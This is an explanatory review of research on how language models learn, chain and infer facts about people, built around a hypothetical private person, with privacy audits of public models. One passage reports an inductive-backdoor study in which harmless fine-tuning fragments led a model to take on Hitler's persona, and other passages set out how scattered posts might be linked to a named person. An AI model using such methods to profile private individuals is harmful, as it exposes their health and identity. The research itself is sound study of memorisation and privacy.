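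Most people who aren't public figures resemble the group with one biography, since the web describes them in one place and one wording. Oda Krellin is slightly easier for a model to learn about than this comparison suggests, because the newsletter and the company page both give the detail right after her name, as the biographies did with birth dates.

Text about other people might also help a model recall one person's facts. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 invented "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and left the original people's single biographies unchanged. They fine-tuned the models only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and from 10.0% to 76.3% with more natural biographies written by a language model. The varied biographies had evidently taught the models to attach details to names in general. The effect depended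 on similar text, and did not appear when a general collection of encyclopedia articles and books replaced the celebrity biographies. Real models are trained on many biographies of famous people, which could help them learn a person's details from a staff page, but perhaps less from a list of race results.

Questions in the training text can help too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, the models answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one fixed biography per person. The web has many pages of questions and answers, so a commercial model may do better than the 9.7% suggests.

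Fine-tuning can make facts about a person retrievable without mentioning that person. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves this for a simplified model. The fine-tuning examples only have to cover enough of the phrases the original training text used to express a relation, such as "works for" or "has a job at". If they cover too few, the model gives wrong answers about facts it still stores. A developer could therefore make Oda's employer retrievable by training a chatbot to answer questions about other people's employers.

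*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which a model can build on, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. In one test, the model learns to pair Paris with a crab, and the researchers check whether it gives the same answer for Munich. The best predictor of success was whether a simple classifier could read the relevant known facts off the model's internal numbers before this training. It remained a better predictor than the model's ability to recall the facts, even after the researchers controlled for how often the subject appeared.

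### Facts learned in one direction only

Next-word training raises the probability of later words given earlier ones. Training on the sentence "Oda Krellin is payroll manager of Pellmore Pumps" therefore makes the job more likely after the name, but nothing in the procedure makes the name more likely after the job. Someone who reads the sentence can easily name the payroll manager of Pellmore Pumps, and many researchers once assumed that a large model could do the same.

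Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on a fact in one order could not recall it in the reverse order. They invented 30 celebrities whose names came first in the training sentences, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 whose descriptions came first. Each sentence was a separate document, and each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. They then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and tested the models with new questions.

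When the training text put the description before the name, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions. When the name came first, it gave the right description for 50.0% of names. With the order reversed at test time, these scores fell to 0.1% and 0.0%. It also gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same data, so it had not even partly learned the link in that direction. Increasing the training set from 3,000 to 40,000 examples did not improve the reversed scores, and neither did adding extra facts that the model saw in both orders. The models could, however, reverse a statement that was in the prompt.

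Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This test is less conclusive than the one with planted facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI's training against revealing personal information might also have suppressed some answers, but Llama models without that training showed the same gap.

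The reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law. A few items account for most mentions and the great majority occur rarely, so a rare fact may appear in only one order. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once reversed, with names kept intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than models trained the usual way with the same amount of computation.

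Two newer studies help explain why a reversed fact has to be learned separately. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for an idealized model that training on one direction leaves the part of the parameters needed for the other direction at exactly zero. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models trained with special methods that let them recall reversed facts. These methods worked only if they made the model predict the item that normally comes first, and the models appeared to store the two directions as separate entries.

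The order of words on the source page therefore matters to somebody compiling a profile. The company page gives Oda's name before her job, so a model could learn to answer "What does Oda Krellin do?" and still fail on "Who is the payroll manager of Pellmore Pumps?". If the page had said "For wage queries, contact our payroll manager, Oda Krellin", the model could learn to answer the second question and still fail on the first. Word order also affects the with-and-without comparison that would show whether a model has linked her job to her town. The test question "In which town does the payroll manager of Pellmore Pumps live?" starts from the job, so a model could fail it even if it could give both her job and her town when asked by name. A fair experiment would also include questions that give her name and ask for each of these facts.

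### Two facts that don't chain

To answer the payroll question, a model must recall one fact and use it to recall another. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning, and they call the item that links the two facts the bridge.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, put 693 chains of linked facts into training data, with the facts in separate documents. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-step question asks where Russ's spouse was born. They fine-tuned four models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of every question and answer. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. They tested the models on the other 243 chains.

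All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also answered the two-step questions well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer without doing so. Balesni and colleagues thought the models might have stored the facts in an unhelpful order, since a model works through its layers once and must recall the first fact before the second. They forced the first facts into early layers and the second facts into later ones, but accuracy stayed at chance. Training the model to represent the bridge internally did not help either.

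The models did better under three other conditions. They answered some questions without written steps when both facts had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when they had learned one of the facts in their original training. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the older ones about 65% of the time. Without written steps, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with almost none when both facts were invented.

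They hypothesize that the form in which a model stores "Hay" as the answer to one question may not work as the starting point for another, but say they can't explain why a single familiar fact makes such a difference.

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied a case in which a model does combine facts. They gave OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, extra training on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked it what language people speak in his city. They ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the most likely. The correct answer ranked about 9 on average before the extra training and 0 afterwards.

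Freezing parts of the model during training showed that the layers storing a new fact affect which questions it can help answer. With the first 24 layers frozen, the model still learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, but the correct language fell to rank 6.5, where 0 is the top. With the last 8 frozen, it stayed at 0.1. This pattern reversed when the new fact was the second step of the chain.

Models also have to learn how to use stored facts in this way. Feng and colleagues invented a verb, "dax", that linked people to cities, and a second one, "wug", that linked them to an animal assigned to the city. A model that saw the "dax" sentences first, or mixed with the others, could work out the animals for new people. It did much worse if the "wug" sentences had all come first. They propose that a model learns to draw conclusions by training on conclusions whose premises it has already learned.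 Web text gives a model far more of this practice with cities and languages than with the nicknames of people in a rowing club, although nobody has measured this.

Tests on real facts are harder to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 2's internal activations as it processed 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". In about 70% of cases, describing the singer made the activations point more strongly to his name. In about 60%, strengthening that signal brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when asked about him directly. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The first effect became more reliable in larger models, but the second did not.

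A model may answer such a question correctly without linking the two facts, because a page about the singer probably mentions his mother and his song together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded this possibility as far as outsiders can. They searched 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared in the same document, so no document in those collections could contain both facts. They tested 41 models and counted only questions for which a model had learned both facts.

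The best models immediately answered about 80% of these questions when the bridge was a country, as in asking for the anthem of the country where a university is located. They answered only 5 or 6% when the bridge was a year, such as someone's birth year. The country result is the clearest sign that ordinary large-scale training can lead a model to combine facts from separate documents without writing out intermediate steps. The evidence is narrow, though, because only 166 of the 7,232 questions had a country as the bridge, and only 28 of those began with a person.

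Countries appear in a great many documents, which may be why the models could use them as a bridge. This fits the two results from Balesni and colleagues, whose models failed when the bridge was an invented spouse and sometimes succeeded when it was a real programming language. Balesni and colleagues also note that the gap between immediate and written-out answers may be narrowing in larger models.

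### Listing facts and chaining them

A model could build a profile of Oda Krellin by recalling each fact from her name or by using one fact to find another, and the experiments have different implications for each. If a user asks "Who is Oda Krellin?", the model can write that she lives in Tarnwick and then that she manages a payroll. This combines the newsletter with the company page, but the model can recall each fact directly from her name, so the failures at chaining don't apply. None of these experiments planted two facts about one person in two documents and asked for both, but the request requires only recall of single facts, which the models of Balesni and colleagues did almost perfectly. The obstacle is whether a model can recall a detail that appeared only once in its training text, in one wording.

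A model must chain facts when documents identify the same person differently, as with Oda's name and greywren61, her nickname on the forum posts. Suppose the club also publishes a list of its forum moderators with the entry "Oda Krellin (greywren61)". To say immediately what illness Oda Krellin has, a model must go from her name to the nickname and from there to the post about lupus. Both facts are rare, and hardly anyone has written about the nickname that links them. Balesni and colleagues found chance-level accuracy under these conditions, even with 30 paraphrases of every fact.

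This gives Oda limited protection, because many current chatbots reason in writing before they answer. A user could also connect the facts by asking for her nickname and then asking what greywren61 has posted about. It matters more that the moderators' list puts her name first. This helps someone who starts with her name and wants to find her posts, but gives little help to someone who has read the posts and wants to know who wrote them.

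A chain can also arise within a single biography. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, each person's employer determined the city they worked in. The models tended to attach the city to the company instead of the person, and questions about the city had the lowest accuracy of the six kinds. A model might similarly learn that Oda works for Pellmore Pumps and where the company is based, but not answer when asked directly which city she works in.

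### Details scattered over many posts

*PANORAMA* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2025) provides the data set closest to Oda's situation. It covers 9,674 invented people, each with a job, family, finances and medical details that are consistent with each other. A language model wrote an encyclopedia-style article about each person, then wrote social media messages, forum threads, reviews, comments and small ads in that person's voice. The data set has 384,789 texts, or about 39 posts per person plus the article. The invented people use different names and handles on different sites, as real people do, but Selvam and Ghosh made sure that most posts contain enough context for a reader to work out that they share an author. A model trained on these posts would often have to link them by the person's circumstances because they have no name in common.

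Selvam and Ghosh tested whether a model memorizes posts, not whether it can combine information about one person across posts. They trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, further on part of the data and checked whether it could complete posts from their opening words. The share of close matches rose from 8.8% when each post appeared once to 51.2% when it appeared 25 times. These figures probably rest on only 125 test passages, 25 for each of five kinds of post, since every percentage reported for a single kind is a multiple of 4. Selvam and Ghosh mention possible tests of combining information, but acknowledge that the data set lacks the questions and answers needed for extraction tests.

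Anyone running such a test would also have to leave out the articles, because each one gathers many of a person's details in one place, and a model trained on the whole data set could answer from the article without linking any posts. A follow-up from July 2026, Thornton, Pritom and Gupta's *PANOPTICON*, uses the same invented people for a different purpose. It contains 67,718 prompts of the kind these people might type into a chatbot, and the researchers study whether an attacker can reconstruct a prompt from a model's internal signals. They did not train a model on scattered posts and ask it to link them.

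No published experiment appears to have scattered one invented person's details over separate documents during large-scale pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues put all of a person's details in one text. They could use the same method but spread each person's nine details over nine pages, using one name throughout for some people and changing nicknames for others. Some correct answers would still be guesses, since even their models trained without planted biographies could often infer a nationality from a name.

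## Training experiments where no document states the answer

In the experiments with invented biographies, at least one document stated each fact the model needed. Training can also teach a model facts that no document states and that appear only as a pattern across many documents. For example, two hundred posts by one user, each revealing as little as a complaint about an icy slipway, might together reveal the user's town, occupation and rough age, even if no post mentions them.

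Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, distinguishes two times when out-of-context reasoning can happen. In two-step recall, the model presumably reasons while it computes its answer. In inductive out-of-context reasoning, some of the reasoning can happen earlier, during training, as the model finds a compact way to represent many examples.

### Finding a city from its distances

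The best-known test is in *Connecting the Dots*, which replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random codes such as "City 50337". It then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions about how far each coded city was from a known city, and in which direction. In one example, the question is how far City 50337 is from Sydney, and the answer is 16,900 km.

They used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model could not simply name a close neighbour. They also shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km and rounded it, so that it would not match a figure the model had seen before. They compared each hidden city with 500 known cities, for both distance and direction, in five wordings, which makes 5,000 examples. Another 45 comparisons among the hidden cities bring the total to 5,045 per city. They repeated the fine-tuning ten times with new codes,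 wordings and known cities.

Three exact distances are enough to fix a point on the globe, but no training example gave the model more than one. The model could learn hundreds of separate distances for City 50337, or it could learn to treat the code as a name for somewhere near Paris and predict all of them from geography it already knows. Training still favors the second option, because it lowers the error on every example about the city.

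After fine-tuning, the researchers asked which city each code stood for, a question that appeared nowhere in the training examples. The models named the correct city 56% of the time on average. Since a model might say "Paris" often whatever the question, the researchers also measured how often it gave each city's name across all the codes. If $\bar P(c)$ is the average probability of answering city $c$ when the prompt contains a randomly chosen code, the baseline is

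$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5} \bar P(c) \le \frac{1}{5}$$

A model that ignored the codes could not average more than 20%, because the five probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The models also used what they had inferred. When they were asked to pick a common food in the hidden city from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%.

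GPT-4's typical error on distances to cities it had not seen in fine-tuning was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 was much more accurate on questions about the hidden cities. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because OpenAI does not disclose how the two models differ or how its fine-tuning service treats them.

### The same clues in the prompt

The researchers also put up to 200 of the examples about a city into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without the fine-tuning, and had it answer without written reasoning. It did no better than the baseline. GPT-4o did better, but still worse than the fine-tuned models.

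The comparison gives fine-tuning an advantage because it used about 25 times as many examples per city, although going from 10 examples in the prompt to 200 barely helped. It still suggests that the models infer the city during fine-tuning, because a model that can't identify the city from 200 examples in the prompt is unlikely to do so by silently recalling memorized distances when asked. *Connecting the Dots* concludes that this is probably what happens. If so, the models' parameters contain a conclusion that no training document states, and searching those documents for "Paris" next to the code would find nothing.

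### Where the method fails

The experiment used famous cities because it didn't work well with others. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 models identified it as Istanbul, even with added distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

Other tasks in the study tested whether models can learn a quantity that no single example reveals. In one, each example gave the result of one flip of a coin that landed on one side either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart takes many flips. After $n$ flips, the observed share varies around the true one with a standard deviation of roughly

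$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{n}}$$

which is 0.039 for 122 flips. The midpoint between the two coins, 0.75, is then about 1.3 standard deviations from each, so even an ideal observer would be wrong about one time in ten. The models had 1,500 examples per coin. When the researchers asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8. But the models trained on the stronger coin preferred it more, and this difference let the researchers sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. The information was in the parameters, although a user who asked a model trained on the weaker coin would have received the wrong answer. GPT-3.5 also failed to distinguish biased coins from fair ones, which GPT-4 could do.

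The results for arithmetic functions were just as uneven. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs wrote out the function $x - 1$ correctly about 65% of the time but never $x + 5$, for which they often gave $x + 2$ or $x + 3$. In a harder version, the researchers removed the label that tied the examples together. They chose two functions and used one or the other at random for each example, without naming either. The models did better than the baseline at identifying the two functions, but their accuracy was poor. Forum posts that share an author but no nickname are more like this version than like the city task, where every example included the code.

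### Moving towards a concept the model already has

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked inside fine-tuned models to find out why such inference works. They used Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. When they attached the add-on to a single layer, it shifted the model's internal numbers in almost the same direction whatever the text was, even for an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

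Such a fixed addition is called a steering vector. Wang and colleagues found that training a steering vector directly, without the add-on, still produced a model that drew the unstated conclusion. In one task, the training examples showed cautious choices but never labelled them as cautious. The words that best matched the resulting vector included "cautious" and "lowering", along with words for reduction in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. They hypothesize that the original model already represents the general concept, and fine-tuning pushes the model towards it. That would explain why a model can infer Paris from a few thousand distances and then answer questions about French food, since the concept is already connected to everything the model knows about Paris.

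The evidence for cities is less direct. Wang and colleagues compared the learned vector for a code with the difference between the model's internal numbers for the real name and for the code, and found little similarity. Repeating the training also produced quite different vectors. Whether the model could infer the cities depended on the training method. With add-ons on all layers, Gemma could barely answer questions about the hidden cities, while a single add-on at one of several middle layers worked to some extent. Wang and colleagues think the smaller add-on probably does better because it has less room to overfit, or fit the training examples too closely to generalize.

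If the hypothesis is right, private people have some protection. Most models have no concept of Oda Krellin for fine-tuning to push them towards.

### Preferences nobody could know in advance

However, the answer doesn't always have to be familiar. When *Connecting the Dots* repeated the function task with larger random constants, the models did well even on functions such as $x + 883$. They were familiar with addition but had to learn the number 883 from the examples.

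A similar experiment with people's preferences is more relevant to profiling. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices by 100 characters, most of them known from fiction or similar sources only by name as far as the task was concerned. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two apartments that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100. If $o_i$ is an option's value on feature $i$, converted to a common scale, the character chose the option with the higher score:

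$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Each character made 50 choices in the training data, and none of the 5,000 examples stated a weight. Because the weights were random, knowing Shakespeare's play did not help predict whether Macbeth would prefer low ceilings or high ones. The models learned to choose much as the characters would have. Weights estimated from the models' new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

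In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing for a character. The stated weights correlated with those behind the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models before fine-tuning. At 0.54, the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones, so the descriptions were broadly right but often wrong in detail. After the researchers fine-tuned the models to state the weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

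This is good evidence that a model can describe somebody's tastes from scattered decisions when no document describes them. The setting made this easier, though, because every example named the character and every choice followed the same formula. The models were also trained to make the choices themselves, and Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models produced the descriptions by examining their own decision process or in some other way.

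### From harmless answers to an identity

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) ran the published experiment closest to assembling an identity from fragments. They fine-tuned a model on harmless biographical answers that together fit Adolf Hitler, although no single answer identified him, and the model took on his persona. Terry (2026) reports in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* that the same researchers found that a model trained to give bird names from the 19th century behaved in general as if it were living in that century.

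A persona is weaker evidence of identification than a name, because a model can adopt someone's general outlook without representing who that person is. Still, the fragments led the model to something that none of them stated. Hitler is also very far from being a private person. Models read an enormous amount about him in pretraining, so if Wang and colleagues are right about steering, a small push toward him would make the model draw on all of it.

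Terry tried a similar experiment with a less distinctive target, and it failed. He fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 100 answers to the question "What's your favorite sports team?". One version of the answers included only teams from the American South, and another only teams from coastal states. He expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal, matching the politics people associate with those regions. He then asked each model to rate its agreement with nine political positions from 0 to 9.

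Both models' answers differed clearly from the original model's but resembled each other. Both supported abortion and the right to bear arms more than the original did. Each sometimes rated its support for gay marriage at 1, where the original gave 9 with near certainty. When Terry asked for explanations, many were incoherent or contradicted the rating. He suggests the training may simply have taught the models to express opinions, or made them less coherent.

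Comparison with the coastal model showed that the southern model's greater support for gun rights was not an inference from sports to politics. If he had trained only the southern model, it could have been mistaken for one. Any claim that a model has inferred an identity from fragments needs the same kind of comparison, with models trained on as many fragments about someone else.

### Recognizing someone from a description

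A model might also work in the other direction, from behaviour it observes to the person a training document describes as behaving that way. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson call this out-of-context abduction (*Out-of-Context Abduction*, 2025). Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation of an observation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross replies only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no sample replies. They then gave the model a conversation in which it appeared to have already replied like one of the chatbots, and asked it for its name.

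GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, but this is less impressive because it also gave that name 49% of the time before any replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to say Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

In a second experiment, the researchers also removed the sample replies from the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with an increasing share of words beginning with vowels. A model that had read the descriptions reached a share of 50% after four rounds, while a model that hadn't read them took all seven. The model that had read them also called itself Axolotl more often than at the start during the first five rounds, but the rate declined after the second round and later fell below its starting level. Imran and colleagues can't tell whether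 the model had stopped making the inference or had begun to forget the descriptions.

For Oda Krellin, the equivalent would be training a model on a club page that describes her habit of complaining about the slipway, and the model then naming her when shown an unsigned complaint. GPT-4o succeeded for one of just three candidates, each with an unmistakable habit. The web has millions of candidates, and most of their habits are common.

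### Traits that a model takes from other people

A pattern across documents can also hold for a group of people. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on short statements about 100 invented people, divided into five groups of 20. For four members of each group, the training data gave two facts, such as "Daniel Gray was born in Brazil" and "Daniel Gray codes in Assembly". For the other 16, it gave only the country. They then tested whether the models would supply the programming language paired with that country.

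They ranked the ten possible answers, five countries and five programming languages, as Feng and colleagues had done, so 0 is again the best score. A model that had learned only to answer with a programming language, and guessed among the five, would average a rank of 2. For comparison, the table also shows two facts that are actually related, the city where someone lives and the language they speak.

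| Model | City to spoken language | Country of birth to programming language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| OLMo | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.13 | 3.63 |

Three of the five models clearly learned the meaningless link from four examples per group and applied it to new people. These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several training speeds and reported whichever did best on the test people. But the effect also appeared when the researchers used 500 real names and assigned them birthplaces paired at random with sports.

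Huang, Zhu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of one layer. Ordinary training favours solutions built from few underlying patterns. If everyone born in Brazil shares one pattern, and that pattern leads to Assembly for four of them, it leads to Assembly for the rest. In their analysis, the outcome depends on the share of people for whom the training data gives both facts, not on whether one fact causes the other.

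The same mechanism could produce an unstated fact about Oda Krellin. If a few Tarnwick rowers mention their lupus online, a model might attribute the illness to her because she also rows in Tarnwick. The model would appear to have connected her name with the forum posts, but the answer would come entirely from other people's details. Even if the answer were correct, an evaluator would have to check whether the model also attributes lupus to every other member of the club.

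### From hidden cities to private people

These experiments show that a model can learn a fact about a labelled subject from many documents, none of which states that fact. If the same holds for private people, a model might infer what greywren61 is like, or it might make the separate inference that greywren61 is Oda Krellin.

A model needs no prior knowledge of the user to work out what she is like. Lupus, payroll work and a liking for early mornings are familiar concepts, and the results for random preferences suggest that a model can attach them to a new label. Her small town is harder, since a model that mistakes Ankara for Istanbul might well replace Tarnwick with the nearest large port. To identify the user as Oda, the model would also need to have learned enough about Oda from other text to recognize the match. A race result and a staff page, each appearing once in training, probably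 aren't enough.

Ordinary people also leave too few clues. The city models had 5,045 examples per city and the preference models had 50 choices per character, while the forum account greywren61 has two posts. Someone who has written on one forum under one nickname for 15 years may have thousands of posts, so the lack of clues protects occasional users much more than prolific ones.

The clues in the city experiment were also unusually clean. Every clue about a city used the same code for it, and the model was trained only on its answers, which were almost all distances or directions. A system prompt told the model that the codes stood for real cities. In web text, most of the words a model trains on reveal nothing about the author, and people change nicknames, move house, joke and share names with others.

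Finally, the researchers trained an already finished model on their examples alone. The city experiment did resemble pretraining in one way, because the model saw each example only once, although each comparison appeared in five wordings. In pretraining, though, clues about one person are scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens, and the model may not yet know what they imply when it meets them. *Connecting the Dots* predicts that this would make the inference harder, but adds that the greater variety of real text could help. The paper concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. The strongest model it fine-tuned was GPT-4, so that conclusion is weak evidence about today's models.

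A more direct test would replace the famous city with an unknown person. Researchers could pretrain a model on ordinary web text mixed with short biographies of several thousand invented people, then add posts under new nicknames, with details that match some of those people. They would vary the number of posts from two to a few thousand and ask the model who is behind each nickname. A second group of models, trained on the same biographies but with the posts reassigned to other nicknames, would show how often a model gives the right name by chance.

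## Audits of what public models say about a named person

An audit asks a released model for many attributes of a named person and compares the answers with the truth. This addresses the concern of somebody worried about a profile more directly than experiments with invented people, which can show what a model is able to learn. The association tests on trained models mostly asked for an email address or a phone number, while audits also ask about occupation, birthplace, religion or illness, which are closer to what people mean by a profile.

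### Ranking true facts against false ones

A single refusal or vague answer from a chatbot reveals little. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, instead measured the probability a model assigns to true and false statements about a person. The statements come from WikiMem, which Staufer built from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact about a person as a property and a value. WikiMem covers 243 properties, from occupation and spouse to blood type and criminal convictions. For each property, it has several differently worded test sentences and 100 false values taken from other people's entries.

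The method uses the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which adds up the prediction error over all the tokens of a sentence. A low NLL means that the model finds the sentence likely. Comparing raw values would favour common answers, so Staufer corrects for two things. One is what the model predicts for an unnamed person, $h_0$, as in "This person's occupation is". The other is what it predicts for look-alike names $\tilde h$, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. The score for person $h$ and value $v$ is

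$$s(h,v) = \big[\text{NLL}(h_0,v) - \text{NLL}(h,v)\big] - \alpha\,\underset{\tilde h}{\text{avg}}\big[\text{NLL}(h_0,v) - \text{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

Staufer sets $\alpha$ to 1. The terms for the unnamed person then cancel, which leaves a much simpler formula:

$$s(h,v) = \underset{\tilde h}{\text{avg}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde h,v) - \text{NLL}(h,v)$$

The score is therefore high if the model gives a value a higher probability after the real name than after its look-alikes. Suppose the sentence is "Oda Krellin's occupation is ___" and a model gives the hypothetical probabilities below. The words before the blank add the same amount to every score, so the calculation can omit them.

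| Occupation | After "Oda Krellin" | After look-alike names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll manager | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 7.60 − 6.21 = 1.39 |
| Nurse | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.51 − 3.51 = 0 |
| Teacher | 0.04 | 0.06 | 2.81 − 3.22 = −0.41 |

The true occupation ranks first, so Staufer would count it as memorized. But the model assigns "teacher" 20 times the probability, so a user who asked what Oda does would probably get the wrong answer. The method can detect faint traces of a fact that an ordinary question would miss, so it is useful for finding what information a model contains but does not reliably predict what users will see.

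Staufer used WikiMem to test 15 open models with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters. The test covered 200 people from Wikidata, half with a large presence on Wikipedia and half with a small one. It used only five of WikiMem's 243 properties: occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a memorization rate of 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. The paper is unclear about whether this is the share of wordings that succeeded or the share of facts for which all 11 wordings succeeded. If one successful wording is enough, the rate for the well-known people exceeds 80%, but with 11 attempts against 100 false values, about one fact in ten could succeed by chance.

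Staufer also tried prompts that began with up to four other true facts about the person, as someone with a partial profile might. This lowered the rate in every model. Staufer assumes that the extra facts made more continuations plausible, so the true one stood out less.

The models also did badly on sex or gender. Llama's rate dropped to nearly zero after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. Staufer suspects that safety training suppressed the answer. A simpler explanation is that the scrambled version of a woman's name often still looks like a woman's name, so subtracting the results for look-alike names removes most of the signal. The correction is meant to do this, because without it an audit can't easily separate what a model has learned about a person from what the name suggests.

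### Fifty features and eight models

Commercial chat models don't usually let outsiders score a sentence of their choice. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) therefore turns the method into a completion task and introduces LMP2, a browser tool that lets people audit their own names. The tool cuts a sentence off after the first two letters of a value and instructs the model to complete the last word. In the paper's example, a model given "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" might complete the word as "Hogwarts".

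For each attribute, LMP2 builds prompts from the first two letters of the true value and from 20 random letter pairs, each in up to five wordings. With one true value, this usually makes 105 prompts, five of which contain the true letters. The tool then ranks the answers, mainly by frequency, and reports a "confidence" that is high when the answers concentrate on one value.

Staufer and Morehouse chose 50 features from WikiMem and tested eight models, including five commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere Command A). They compared famous people with 100 invented names, which they had checked with a search engine. Confidence was generally higher for the famous people, and the gap was clear for GPT-5 and Grok-3 but less clear for Gemini Flash 2.0. The invented people had no true values, so their prompts presumably contained only random beginnings, which may explain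 part of the gap.

A confident answer could still be wrong. The models often settled on a default, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a phone number, most noticeably for the invented names. A stable, confident answer about Oda Krellin could therefore be one the model gives for anyone it has never encountered.

### What 303 people found under their own names

Staufer and Morehouse then recruited 303 adults from 19 EU countries. Each participant entered a full name, chose three of the 50 features, typed in the true answers and judged what GPT-4o produced. Overall, 45% of GPT-4o's top answers were correct. The table compares some of these results with GPT-4o's precision for famous people, the share of its selected answers that matched a true value. The two columns use different scoring methods, so small differences between them mean little.

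| Feature | Famous people | EU participants |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 99% | 94% (101 of 107) |
| Sexual orientation | 88% | 84% (51 of 61) |
| Native language | 92% | 77% (43 of 56) |
| Eye colour | 92% | 72% (39 of 54) |
| Hair colour | 79% | 72% (31 of 43) |
| Languages spoken | 86% | 63% (19 of 30) |
| Citizenship | 89% | 62% (18 of 29) |
| Place of birth | 70% | 38% (15 of 39) |
| Residence | 46% | 29% (7 of 24) |
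| Employer | 37% | 14% (1 of 7) |
| Occupation | 61% | 7% (2 of 30) |
| Date of birth | 83% | 4% (2 of 45) |
| Medical condition | 29% | 0% (0 of 9) |
| Phone number | 16% | 0% (0 of 4) |

The study's main result is that GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 features for ordinary people. The first seven rows of the table show seven of them. The other four rest on very few answers: the number of people the participant had killed (7 of 8), facial hair (10 of 14), awards received (2 of 3) and place of education (6 of 10). The first of these was easy to get right, since the correct answer was presumably zero, and in the wider audit the models returned zero about 80% of the time.

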